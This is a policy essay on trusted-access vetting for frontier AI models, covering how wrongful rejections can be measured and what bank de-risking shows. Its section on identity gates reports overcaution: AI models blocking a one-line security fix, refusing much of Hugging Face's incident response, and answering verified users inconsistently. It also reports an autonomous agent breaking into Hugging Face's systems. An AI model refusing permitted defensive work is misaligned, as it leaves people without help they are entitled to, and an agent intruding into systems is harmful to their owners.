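The case for it is that developers rarely see their wrongful rejections. An approved user who carries out an attack may end up in the news, but a wrongly rejected researcher usually just goes away. A developer that learns only from visible mistakes will keep tightening its checks and never find out that it has gone too far. If the errors fall mainly on small institutions or poorer countries, the people affected may also be the least able to complain. Measuring errors by group would show the developer whom it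 is wrongly rejecting, and appeals would help those individuals.

Wybitul comes closest to offering remedies for wrongful rejection. For researchers whose countries don't issue the required certificate, Wybitul proposes working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime. Wybitul also suggests that developers could introduce the system for some users first and measure the burden on them. This trial is meant to help balance safety against usefulness overall, but it could also compare countries or kinds of employer if the developer recorded them.

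*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues more broadly that selective restriction of access to AI "lacks moral justification" and that current regulation largely ignores the problem. It predicts that companies will restrict access by location and institutional affiliation, among other criteria, but it mainly addresses matters such as subscription prices and traffic limits. Someone can think it unfair to charge a student in Nairobi too much for a chatbot and still want a check on who gets help with dangerous viruses.

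European law provides a possible model for the measurements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose how well those systems perform, including differences between groups of people. A similar duty for trusted access programmes might require them to disclose false rejection rates by country and type of institution. This would be a new use of the idea, since the existing duty covers an AI system's performance and not a company's choice of customers. Even under the Act, some information about high-risk systems in law enforcement and migration is not public, which makes outside scrutiny harder.

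AI developers know about the problem in other settings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions automated systems that rejected a disproportionate number of loan applications from minority groups, and treats this as a fault. It doesn't examine whether the bank-style checks it proposes for AI users would also reject these groups disproportionately.

The June directive led others to ask for fair procedures. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that 54 security professionals wrote to the US government to demand an "open, scientific and transparent process". They included Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and Joe Levy,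 the head of the security company Sophos. Anthropic and the signatories were addressing the government, but a rejected applicant could reasonably make the same demand of a developer.

Equal treatment raises several difficulties. A developer can't measure errors by nationality without asking for nationality, which some applicants would rather not give. Explaining each rejection in detail also helps dishonest applicants improve their next attempt. And if people in one country are harder to check, reviewers can only lower the false rejection rate there to match other countries by being more lenient, which means more false acceptances. A supporter of strict vetting would refuse that trade for the most dangerous models.

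### No identity gate

In November 2026 an engineer who blogs as techtipsy asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a project. It found a problem that needed a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards then interrupted the work. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) complains that an exemption would require an ID document, data retention and a wait of several business days, and might still be refused. The engineer already had control of the product and wanted only to protect it. Anthropic's rules allow anyone to fix known problems in their own code, so the filter may have made a mistake, but the remedy Anthropic offered was still to apply for verification.

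Some people reject identity as the test. Control of a product is better evidence than a passport that someone is allowed to repair it. Credentials also favour people with well-known employers, who can document their work more easily than an equally careful freelancer. These critics would rather have AI developers look at what people do, or refuse a short list of dangerous requests from everyone.

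The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a version of this argument in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. Ng compares a model to a hammer, which can only be made so safe, and would put more emphasis on using models responsibly. Ng still thinks models should decline some requests, such as those for detailed instructions on harming people or help with clearly criminal acts. Those limits would apply to everyone, whatever their employer or country.

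Users who pass an identity check may still be refused. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reported complaints that verified users can send a model the same request on different days and get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained that it's almost impossible to find out whether a suspected flaw is harmless in practice without trying to exploit it. A defender therefore has to do some of the things that a filter would associate with an attacker.

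Opponents of strict safeguards most often cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models that were being tested. Hugging Face's team tried to investigate with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026), so the team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said that the closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the burden that restrictive models place on teams responding to an attack in progress.

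This incident is also a decent argument for identity checks. If a model can't distinguish a responder from an attacker, a record showing that the user works for Hugging Face might help. But the team would have needed approval before the attack, because Anthropic's target of seven business days is much too slow for someone who applies during a break-in.

Opponents of an identity gate also doubt that it stops many criminals. Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that the software controlling what goes in and out of a model matters as well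 as the model, and that smaller open models with better software can match the leading ones.

If this is right, barring applicants prevents less harm than the earlier arithmetic assumed. Suppose nine of the 10 malicious applicants would do the same damage with another model. Barring all 10,000 applicants then prevents one misuse instead of 10, and is worthwhile only if that misuse would do more harm than the 9,990 legitimate users would do good.

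In July 2026, however, open models were still considerably less capable than closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight. The test was a simulated 32-step break-in at a company. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest closed models finished the attack six or seven times in ten. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is a fair guide to what an attacker might gain from unrestricted access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the gap is narrowing. An attacker might also get better results from the open model than the evaluators did by running it with better software.

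Refusing only certain outputs also has problems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and extra safeguards, which it acknowledged many users found too broad. A developer that knows nothing about its users has to either answer an ambiguous request for everyone or refuse it for everyone, and such refusals annoyed techtipsy.

A developer might avoid this by judging conduct. A pattern of misuse over many requests is harder to disguise than the purpose of a single question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends monitoring for such patterns, although it warns that detectors can flag too many harmless requests. Monitoring also tends to catch misuse only after it has started. When Anthropic caught the espionage group in 2025, the group had already got into some of its targets.

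It is also hard to judge conduct without keeping records. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable so it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. Some legitimate researchers can't accept that. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that the company looks for flaws on local machines so that the material never leaves its control. Unlike an identity check, monitoring doesn't require a famous employer, but it can exclude people whose work is confidential.

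Most of these critics are writing about cybersecurity. Their argument is weaker for biology, where defenders can't release a fix overnight and the harm from a single mistake could spread.

### What would settle the argument

A developer can't show that its errors treat applicants equally unless someone can measure false rejections. Without those measurements, supporters of strict vetting also don't know how much harm they are accepting.

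A company may reject an applicant because checking them properly would cost more than their business is worth. Supporters of strict vetting assume instead that reviewers turn people away because they might do harm. Rejections made to save money would fall heavily on small customers and on applicants from places where documents are hard to verify, and might make nobody safer.

Nationality and employer are useful to reviewers only if they predict misuse, or at least predict who could divert the access or come under government pressure. Evidence on whether they do could change the minds of advocates of both wide access and strict vetting. If people from a suspect country who do get access behave like everyone else, the case for barring that country is much weaker. If staff at large institutions misuse access as often as independent researchers do, a well-known employer is a poor reason to approve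 someone.

People also disagree about which error costs more. Let *p* be the share of a group who would misuse the access, *s* the chance that refusing them stops the misuse, *H* the harm of one misuse, and *B* the good that one legitimate user does. Barring the whole group is worthwhile compared with admitting everyone in it when

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Advocates of strict vetting mostly argue that *H* is enormous, while advocates of open-weight models mostly argue that *s* is small. Both could be right about different capabilities. A developer might then have good reason to bar a group from a model that helps design viruses but give the same people a model that finds flaws in software. Checking individuals is better than barring or admitting the whole group if the checks are accurate and cheap enough. Older vetting systems offer more evidence about the accuracy and cost of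 checks than about anything else.

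## How wrongful rejections can be counted and compared

Measuring a check's accuracy requires comparing its decisions with what applicants did afterwards. A rejected applicant never gets the chance to misuse the access, so nobody learns whether the rejection was right. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is a recorded outcome, which exists only for people whom an earlier decision-maker let through. The paper's main example is bail, where a judge has to release a defendant for the court to learn whether they will fail to return.

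D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. The company could use repayment records to see who was right when the system would have rejected someone an officer had approved, but not when the system would have approved someone an officer had rejected, because no loan had been made. D'Amour adds that a bad loan costs the lender money, while a wrongful rejection mostly hurts the applicant.

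Studying only accepted applicants doesn't solve this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants gave misleading estimates of both accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool. Researchers have four main ways around the problem, all of them incomplete.

### Sending in matched applicants

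In an audit experiment, researchers send a decision-maker applications that match in everything except one trait, such as nationality. If the decision-maker refuses the foreign applicants more often, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, nationality caused the difference. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that social scientists widely consider audit experiments a gold standard for detecting discrimination. A field experiment on banks, covered in the next section, used a version of this method.

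Audits work better on a whole market than on one organisation. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) explains that an employer that discriminates may still treat a handful of fictitious applicants alike, by calling none of them back. To test a single AI developer, researchers would therefore have to send it many applications, but invented people can't pass a government ID check. Researchers also can't apply to programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, where the developer picks the members. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes the same obstacle for jobs that employers fill through personal contacts.

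Tests with real volunteers can directly measure false rejections at the identity check. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested products from five vendors with 3,991 people. One product, code-named Marmot, failed to verify 10.5% of genuine users, which was a comparatively low error rate. Its rate was between 6% and 15% for every demographic group. Another, Dingo, rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than the study's statistical limits for equal treatment allowed. These results don't show how well reviewers judge what applicants want the access for.

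### One rule, unequal errors

The two applicants in an audit normally have the same documents. Real applicants from different countries often have different documents, so a rule that never mentions country can still reject far more honest people from one country than from another.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 legitimate applicants, and the holder rejects anyone who can't supply an independent record of their work. In the first group 98% can supply one, and in the second 80%. The holder therefore rejects 20 people from the first group and 200 from the second, giving false rejection rates of 2% and 20%. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of well-known and small institutions, even though the reviewers have treated everyone with the same documentation alike.

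An audit that gave both applicants a record would find nothing wrong here. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) credits the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas with the distinction between direct and systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group. Systemic discrimination comes from what happened to them earlier or elsewhere, for instance in a country where few institutions keep records that a foreign company will accept.

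US employment law has dealt with rules like this. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) recounts the case of the Duke Power Company, which began requiring a high school diploma for promotion in 1955. This drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, regardless of its motives, because the diploma had little or no relationship to job performance. That ruling doesn't govern access to AI models, but one can similarly ask whether people without an independent record are more likely to misuse the access. If they aren't, the rule does no better than rejecting people at random.

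### Decisions that are later reversed

The FBI denied 116,587 gun purchases in 2023, received 22,615 challenges and overturned 6,263 denials, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024).

These figures give three different reversal rates. The overturned denials were about 5% of the year's denials, 28% of the challenges, and 34% of the challenges that the FBI had resolved by the end of the year. The 5% is rough because some people may have challenged denials from earlier years. None of the three is a false rejection rate, because calculating one requires the number of eligible buyers who applied. A successful challenge also shows only that the law didn't bar the buyer, not what the buyer would do with the gun.

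The reasons for the reversals are more useful than the rates. In 27% of the overturned cases, fingerprints showed that the buyer wasn't the person in the criminal record. In another 22%, a state's record was incomplete. A vetting programme that matches names against watchlists could make the same kinds of mistake.

Reversals also depend on who manages to appeal. Hausman (2016), in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*, studied US immigration judges using a database of more than 2 million cases. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues but were no more likely to be reversed (Stanford News, *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*, 2015). The harsh judges also decided faster, which left immigrants less time to find a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. Judged by reversal rates alone, these judges would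 have seemed as accurate as the others.

Canadian refugee cases suggest how many errors appeals can miss. A claimant rejected by the refugee board must persuade one Federal Court judge that the case is arguable before getting a full hearing with another. This process overturns 6% of the denials. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimates that 19.4% would be overturned if every claimant got the full hearing. That would have meant about 11,400 successful cases between 1995 and 2012 instead of 3,700. The estimate comes from a statistical model, and a successful hearing doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. Norris also finds that two judges who approve the same share of claimants would disagree on about 13% of cases.

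A low reversal rate is weak evidence that a check is accurate. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no appeals after a failed identity check, so no decision could be reversed on appeal, however many were wrong. Large numbers of reversals, such as those of the US student terminations discussed under visa screening, are more informative, but they still exclude errors that nobody corrected.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

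One reviewer may reject an applicant whom another would have accepted. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences to recover some of the missing outcomes. If an office assigns applications at random, every reviewer gets a similar mix of people. Suppose a strict reviewer accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 8 of those accepted misuse the access, while a lenient reviewer accepts 900 of another 1,000 and 10 of those accepted misuse it. The lenient reviewer has admitted 100 more people but only 2 more who misuse the access, so about 98 of the extra 100 were harmless.

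This simple version assumes the lenient reviewer would have accepted everyone the strict one accepted. Norris's finding on how often judges disagree makes that doubtful.

Arnold and colleagues avoided the assumption. They examined 595,186 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013, assigned more or less at random to 268 judges. If a judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show what share of white and of Black defendants miss court or get arrested again before trial. No judge did that, so they extrapolated from the most lenient judges.

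That share is the base rate, and it is the only missing piece. Suppose a judge releases a share *r* of a group, a share *m* of the whole group is released and then commits misconduct, and the group's base rate is *p*. Then

false rejection rate = 1 − (*r* − *m*) / (1 − *p*).

Court records show what share of all defendants were released before trial and what share were released and then committed misconduct. They don't show the base rate, which is the share who would commit misconduct if everyone were released, so it has to be estimated. The false rejection rate, the share of defendants who would not commit misconduct but are detained anyway, depends on that estimate. If 70% of defendants are released and 15% of all defendants are released and then commit misconduct, a base rate of 30% gives a false rejection rate of 21%, while a base rate of 25% gives 27%.

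In New York, judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants by 6.8 percentage points. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, Arnold and colleagues still found a gap of 4.2 points in their most conservative estimate. The raw gap was therefore partly misleading, but most of it remained. The 4.2-point figure averages the gap among defendants who would have committed misconduct if released with the gap among those who wouldn't, so it is close to, but not exactly, a difference in false rejection rates.

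This method would be hard to repeat for AI access because it needs random assignment, many decisions and misuse that happens often enough to count. If one applicant in 1,000 would misuse a model, admitting 100 more people would produce, on average, 0.1 cases of misuse. A developer that relies on one automated check also has no lenient and strict reviewers to compare.

### Comparing misuse among those accepted

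The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending, compares the outcomes of accepted applicants from different groups. If accepted applicants from one country misuse their access less often than those from another, reviewers may have held the first group to a stricter standard.

The test can mislead because it compares averages, while a reviewer's standard applies to borderline cases. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police officers search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. Each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, and each black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers. The test would suggest that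 officers search black drivers on weaker grounds, even though they apply the same standard to everyone.

Vetting could easily produce the same mistake. Suppose reviewers accept anyone whose risk of misuse looks lower than 5%. In a country with good public records, they can see that some applicants have a 0.1% risk and others a 20% risk, so they accept only the first group. In a country with poor records, they can't tell applicants apart as well, and everyone they accept has a 3% risk. Accepted applicants from the first country misuse the access far less often, so the test wrongly implies that they faced a stricter standard.

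Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the outcome test with a comparison of acceptance rates. They prove that a group faced a higher bar if it was accepted less often and its accepted members had better outcomes. The proof assumes that as the estimated chance of a good outcome rises, the group's share of people at that level steadily rises or steadily falls. They found this roughly true in data on lending, law school, bail and police stops.

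The assumption can fail when one group is easier to judge than the other, which seems likely when countries keep records of very different quality. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The first group's higher search rate and lower rate of finds both suggest bias against it. But the same four numbers can arise when officers search the second group on weaker suspicion, if guilt is easier to spot in that group.

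Reviewers may reject honest people because their nationality really does predict a higher average risk. Arnold and colleagues point out that even a sound outcome test can't detect this accurate statistical discrimination.

### Why the measures can't all be equal

Suppose a developer did manage to measure its errors. It still couldn't make every measure equal across groups that differ in their base rates. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that, in the terms of vetting, reads

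false rejection rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *w* / (1 − *w*) × *c*,

where *p* is the base rate, *w* the share of rejections that are wrong, and *c* the share of malicious applicants whom the reviewers stop. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *w* and *c*, their false rejection rates have to differ.

Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score's defenders correctly said that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Its critics, also correctly, said that it wrongly marked 45% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of the white ones.

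*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for three conditions. The first is that a given risk score corresponds to the same probability of being dangerous in every group. The second is that the average score of harmless people is the same in every group, and the third is that the average score of dangerous people is the same in every group. All three can hold only if every group has the same proportion of dangerous people or the predictions are perfect. The proof applies to human reviewers as well as algorithms.

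A developer can still give groups equal false rejection rates, but it has to give up equality on some other measure. Take two groups of 10,000 applicants, with 10 malicious people in the first and 100 in the second. If reviewers stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly reject 5% of the others in both groups, about 98% of the rejections in the first group are wrong, against 85% in the second. If the developer instead wants rejections to be equally likely to be correct in both groups, and still stops 90% of the malicious applicants in each, honest people in the second group are wrongly rejected at about ten times the rate of those in the first. Supporters of equal treatment would presumably choose equal false rejection rates, since an honest applicant cares about their own chance of getting in.

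The measures conflict less when base rates are close. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes research on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several measures at once when the researchers allowed small differences.

Rates of wrongful rejection can also be made equal without helping the group that was worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates two groups and equalises the rates at which a score wrongly flags people by setting a stricter threshold for the group with fewer errors, which helps nobody in the other group. Chouldechova notes that equal rates overall don't guarantee equal rates within smaller categories. A developer could reject honest Kenyans and Canadians equally often while rejecting honest Kenyans at small laboratories far more often than those at large ones.

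All this assumes that the base rates stay fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) examines what happens when people respond to the rule. In vetting, if half of the honest people in the first group didn't apply because they expected a refusal, while all 10 malicious people still applied, the base rate among applicants would double. The group would look more dangerous even though nobody's intentions had changed.

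A gap in false rejection rates may therefore come from a difference in base rates, a double standard, or a demand for documents that some honest people can't get, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Which evidence deserves most weight

The table ranks types of evidence, strongest first, by how well they can show that legitimate applicants from one group get rejected more often than those from another. The order is a judgement, and a careless audit is weaker evidence than a careful study of reversals.

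| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with matched applicants or people known to be genuine | Whether a trait changes the decision, or how often a check fails genuine people | Matched documents hide unequal access to documents |
| Lenient and strict reviewers with random assignment | Estimated error rates among real applicants | Needs many decisions and fairly common misuse |
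| Reversed decisions | That some rejections were wrong, and often why | Depends on who can appeal |
| Outcome test together with refusal rates | Whether a group faced a higher bar | Can fail if one group is easier to judge |
| Outcome test alone | A possible double standard | Misleads when groups differ in their spread of risk |
| Refusal rates alone | How often a group is refused | Mixes right and wrong refusals |
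| Complaints and interviews | How an error can happen | No indication of how often |

Matched tests rank first because the researchers control the difference between the applicants. For a rule like the one about independent records, though, comparing lenient and strict reviewers is better because it uses real applicants with their actual documents. Reversals would rank higher if an agency re-examined a random sample of its rejections instead of waiting for appeals.

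All of these methods start with people who apply, so they exclude those who gave up before applying. Counting the people wrongly rejected by a categorical exclusion requires estimating how many legitimate users are in the barred group.

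## Do refusals follow danger or the cost of checking? Evidence from banks

Banks are a good case for testing whether companies turn away harmless applicants to save money on checks, because governments and researchers have studied whom banks reject.

### Why a bank refuses customers it doesn't suspect

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets international standards for these checks, and countries write them into national law. A bank that handles criminal money can be fined, in the largest cases billions of dollars. The bank also pays for every check, and customers who send money to riskier countries require closer checks. If it refuses an honest customer, it loses only the fees that customer would have paid.

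The government examiners who inspect banks have similar incentives. Just Security's *Treasury is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-risking* points out that an examiner can get into trouble when a bank helps a criminal but not when it drops an honest customer.

A bank's expected yearly profit on an account is roughly

fees − cost of checks − (chance of a fine × size of the fine).

The table applies this to money transmitters, companies that send money abroad for customers, often migrants supporting their families. The figures are invented. They assume a fine of $100 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an ordinary transmitter causes the bank to be fined.

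| Customer | Fees | Cost of checks | Expected fine | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transmitter | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| Small transmitter with no risk at all | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Large transmitter | $500,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $430,000 |
| Large transmitter, ten times as risky | $500,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $340,000 |

The bank drops the small money transmitter and keeps the large one, even when the large one is ten times as likely to bring a fine. The small company can't keep its account by being honest, because the checks alone cost the bank more than the company pays in fees. It could offer to cover the bank's loss, but that would double its fees.

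This calculation also leaves out most of the harm of a wrongful rejection. In the earlier formula for barring a group, the bank in effect substitutes its own fine for the harm of misuse and its own fees for the good that legitimate users do. It doesn't count the harm to a family abroad that stops receiving money for food.

### The customers banks drop

De-risking is when a bank drops whole classes of customers instead of judging each one. In April 2023 the US Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking, after consulting more than three dozen organisations, including banks, charities and regulators. It concluded that "profitability is the primary factor" in de-risking, in the words of Elizabeth Rosenberg, then an assistant secretary (*Remarks by Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg at Multilateral Roundtable on De-Risking*, 2023).

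Profitability here covers the income a bank expects from a customer, the cost of the checks, and the staff available to do them. According to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, the Treasury also wrote that the risk of financial crime is typically "a key factor in whether accounts can be maintained on a profitable basis". So danger affects these decisions, partly by making customers more expensive to check.

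The strategy names three groups as the worst affected:

- small and medium-sized money transmitters
- charities working in high-risk countries
- foreign banks that send few payments through US banks

All three move money across borders, which makes them expensive to check, and many bring in little revenue. Just Security adds that large transmitters and banks serving wealthy countries tend to keep their accounts. Large and small transmitters do the same kind of business, so the danger of that business alone can't easily explain the difference. Small transmitters may have weaker controls against crime, but they would be at a disadvantage even if their controls were just as good.

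Banks accept that cost matters but blame the government for it. Davis Polk, a law firm, argues that the Treasury played down the role of soaring compliance costs. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation but Lists Steps that Treasury Can* (2023) goes further, calling it somewhat hypocritical to blame the profit motive when regulators make the checks so burdensome. It reports that banks told the Treasury they lacked guidance on what judging each customer by risk means, so they erred on the side of caution. Bank representatives also told GAO, the US government's audit office, that they limited services to money transmitters and charities largely because of their efforts to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, and mentioned the high cost of making sure that money sent to high-risk countries isn't misused.

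These two explanations are compatible, because regulators determine much of the cost and banks decide whether the fees cover it. In both explanations, a bank might reject customers without suspecting them of anything.

In 2012, during a famine in Somalia, US banks closed the accounts of Somali-American companies that sent money there. The banks said they couldn't manage the risk because Somalia had terrorist groups and weak financial controls. The Treasury replied that no government agency had required or even wanted the closures. By 2023, according to Just Security, these companies relied mainly on couriers carrying cash. Money still reached Somalia, but by a route that is harder for the authorities to monitor, so the closures probably prevented less misuse than the banks' caution suggests.

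Just Security cites a 2015 World Bank study in which about 28% of remittance companies and 45% of their agents had no access to banking services. It also reports that 62.5% of nonprofits had trouble getting financial services in 2020, though "trouble" is a broad category. In a survey of US charities working abroad that the Charity & Security Network published in 2017, about two-thirds reported problems. Delayed transfers affected 37% of the charities and account closures only 6%, so a count of closures alone would miss most of the problems.

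### Twelve companies and 5,000 banks

The Treasury's conclusion rests largely on what people told it. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how banks behave by registering companies around the world and asking banks to open accounts for them, a global version of the audit experiments described earlier. An earlier draft of the study, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), gives the details.

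The three researchers used about a dozen consultancies, all belonging to one of them. They e-mailed roughly 5,000 banks in almost every country three times each, at least three months apart. Each e-mail named the company and its country, described its work, and asked what an account would cost and which documents the bank would need. The researchers randomly varied three things.

The first was the country where the company was registered. FATF's standards treat a company as sharing that country's risks, so a bank that follows them should be more careful with a company from Pakistan than with one from New Zealand. The second was the wording. Some e-mails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some said the owner wanted to stay secret. The third was the reward. The e-mails mentioned recent business of more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

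The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 e-mails, a reply rate of 22.7%. The table compares each country group with companies from Australia and New Zealand, the low-risk baseline.

| Where the company was registered | What the location signalled | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A major financial centre | Fewer replies |
| US (Delaware and California) | The country that dominates financial rule-making | Fewer replies |
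| Bangladesh, Papua New Guinea | Corruption | Fewer replies |
| British Virgin Islands, Seychelles | Tax evasion | Fewer replies, and fewer offers that properly required the owner's ID |
| Pakistan | Terrorist financing | Fewer replies, more refusals, and fewer offers with or without proper ID |

A missing reply is hard to interpret. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent the banks a harmless question about whether they served international customers, and about 75% didn't answer that either. The researchers then tried to phone 95 of the silent banks, and more than three-quarters could not be reached on the number given. Most of the silence therefore probably came from banks that don't answer e-mails from strangers, though a bank can also refuse by ignoring a message. Because assignment was random, the differences between countries are still meaningful. Foreign applicants did fare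 slightly worse because of their country, but the effect wasn't closely related to danger, since American and British companies also fared worse.

Pakistan is the clearest case of banks responding to danger. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two Pakistani applicants were a trust and a company whose registration was unfinished. The e-mails disclosed this, and some banks may have objected to it. A request for secrecy also led to more refusals, though refusing someone who won't give their name is easier to defend than refusing someone because of their country.

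Otherwise the banks hardly distinguished between safe and risky customers. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and these scholars expected many more and much larger differences. When banks did react to high risk, they tended to reject the customer rather than ask for more evidence. The rules are meant to get banks to ask for more evidence, which would have given an honest Pakistani company a way to be accepted.

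About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents didn't say the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, so a criminal could have sent a stand-in's passport.

Every company in the experiment was harmless, since it belonged to an academic who had done the work described. Each refusal was therefore a false rejection by the definition used here, although a bank reading one e-mail could not have known that. Pakistani applicants received more false rejections than Australian applicants. The study doesn't give the false rejection rate for ordinary customers, because few of them apply by e-mail from another country on behalf of a company with no history.

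The reward made no measurable difference, which fits poorly with the Treasury's emphasis on profit. A bank that weighed each applicant's value should have been more interested in a company with 60 times the business. Findley and colleagues think that large banks work from "organizational scripts", standard procedures that staff apply to everyone. This may reconcile the two findings, because a bank could decide whether a whole category of customer is worth having, write that into its procedures, and leave staff to apply them without considering the individual. The e-mails were also only first enquiries, while much of the Treasury's evidence concerns accounts that banks later closed.

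### Lost links between banks

Banks also lose accounts with other banks. To send dollars abroad, a bank in Barbados usually needs an account with a larger bank that deals in dollars, called its correspondent. If the correspondent closes the account, the smaller bank's customers may wait longer and pay more to send money, or be unable to send it at all.

The CPMI, a committee of central banks, counted these links from payment messages (CPMI 2023). It classed a correspondent as active if that correspondent sent or received at least one message.

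| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% |
| Oceania | −37.8% |
| Africa | −34.2% |
| Europe except Eastern Europe | −34.2% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% |
| Asia | −29.9% |
| Northern America | −19.4% |

Small islands lost the largest shares of their correspondents. Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 62.6%, and the Caribbean lost 52.1%. But western Africa lost 22.5%, less than western Europe's 31.4%. This pattern would be strange if correspondents had simply been leaving the places with the worst reputation for financial crime.

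The size of a country's economy only partly explains how many correspondent banks it lost. Economies above $1 trillion lost about 12% of their correspondents on average, and smaller ones lost 20 to 22%. Those below $10 billion did no worse than mid-sized ones.

The count also depends on how many banks a country has. The next table gives CPMI's figures for two poorer and two richer countries over the same period.

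| Country | Foreign correspondents | Local banks | Correspondents per local bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | −30.1% | +28.3% | −45.5% |
| Benin | −28.0% | +25.0% | −42.4% |
| Austria | −41.4% | −26.0% | −20.9% |
| Belgium | −28.7% | −4.8% | −25.1% |

Austria did worse than Bangladesh in the first column, but it also lost a quarter of its banks, and a bank that closes or merges no longer needs correspondents. Bangladesh gained banks while losing links, so the average Bangladeshi bank lost more than twice as large a share of its links as the average Austrian bank. New banks in Bangladesh may have struggled to find correspondents willing to serve them, or sent their payments through other local banks.

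In *Blame Game*, Nance and Tsingou doubt that anti-money-laundering rules caused most of this retreat. The number of links fell by 22% during the 2010s, but the number of payments rose by 45% and their total value by 22%, so much of the business had evidently moved to the remaining links. They argue that large banks gained from blaming regulation because the complaint helped them press for lighter rules. Some links may also have ended for good reason. The value of payments fell by 82% in Cyprus and 78% in Latvia, which Nance and Tsingou attribute to scandals over money laundering and tax evasion.

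A lost link is therefore weak evidence of a wrongful rejection. It is better evidence that honest customers in that country have fewer banks to turn to if one wrongly rejects them.

### What stricter rules do to a country

*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compares countries under evaluation by FATF or its regional partners with countries waiting their turn. This comparison is possible because nearly every country is evaluated about once a decade, on a schedule fixed well in advance, and countries make more than 85% of their improvements in the three years around an evaluation.

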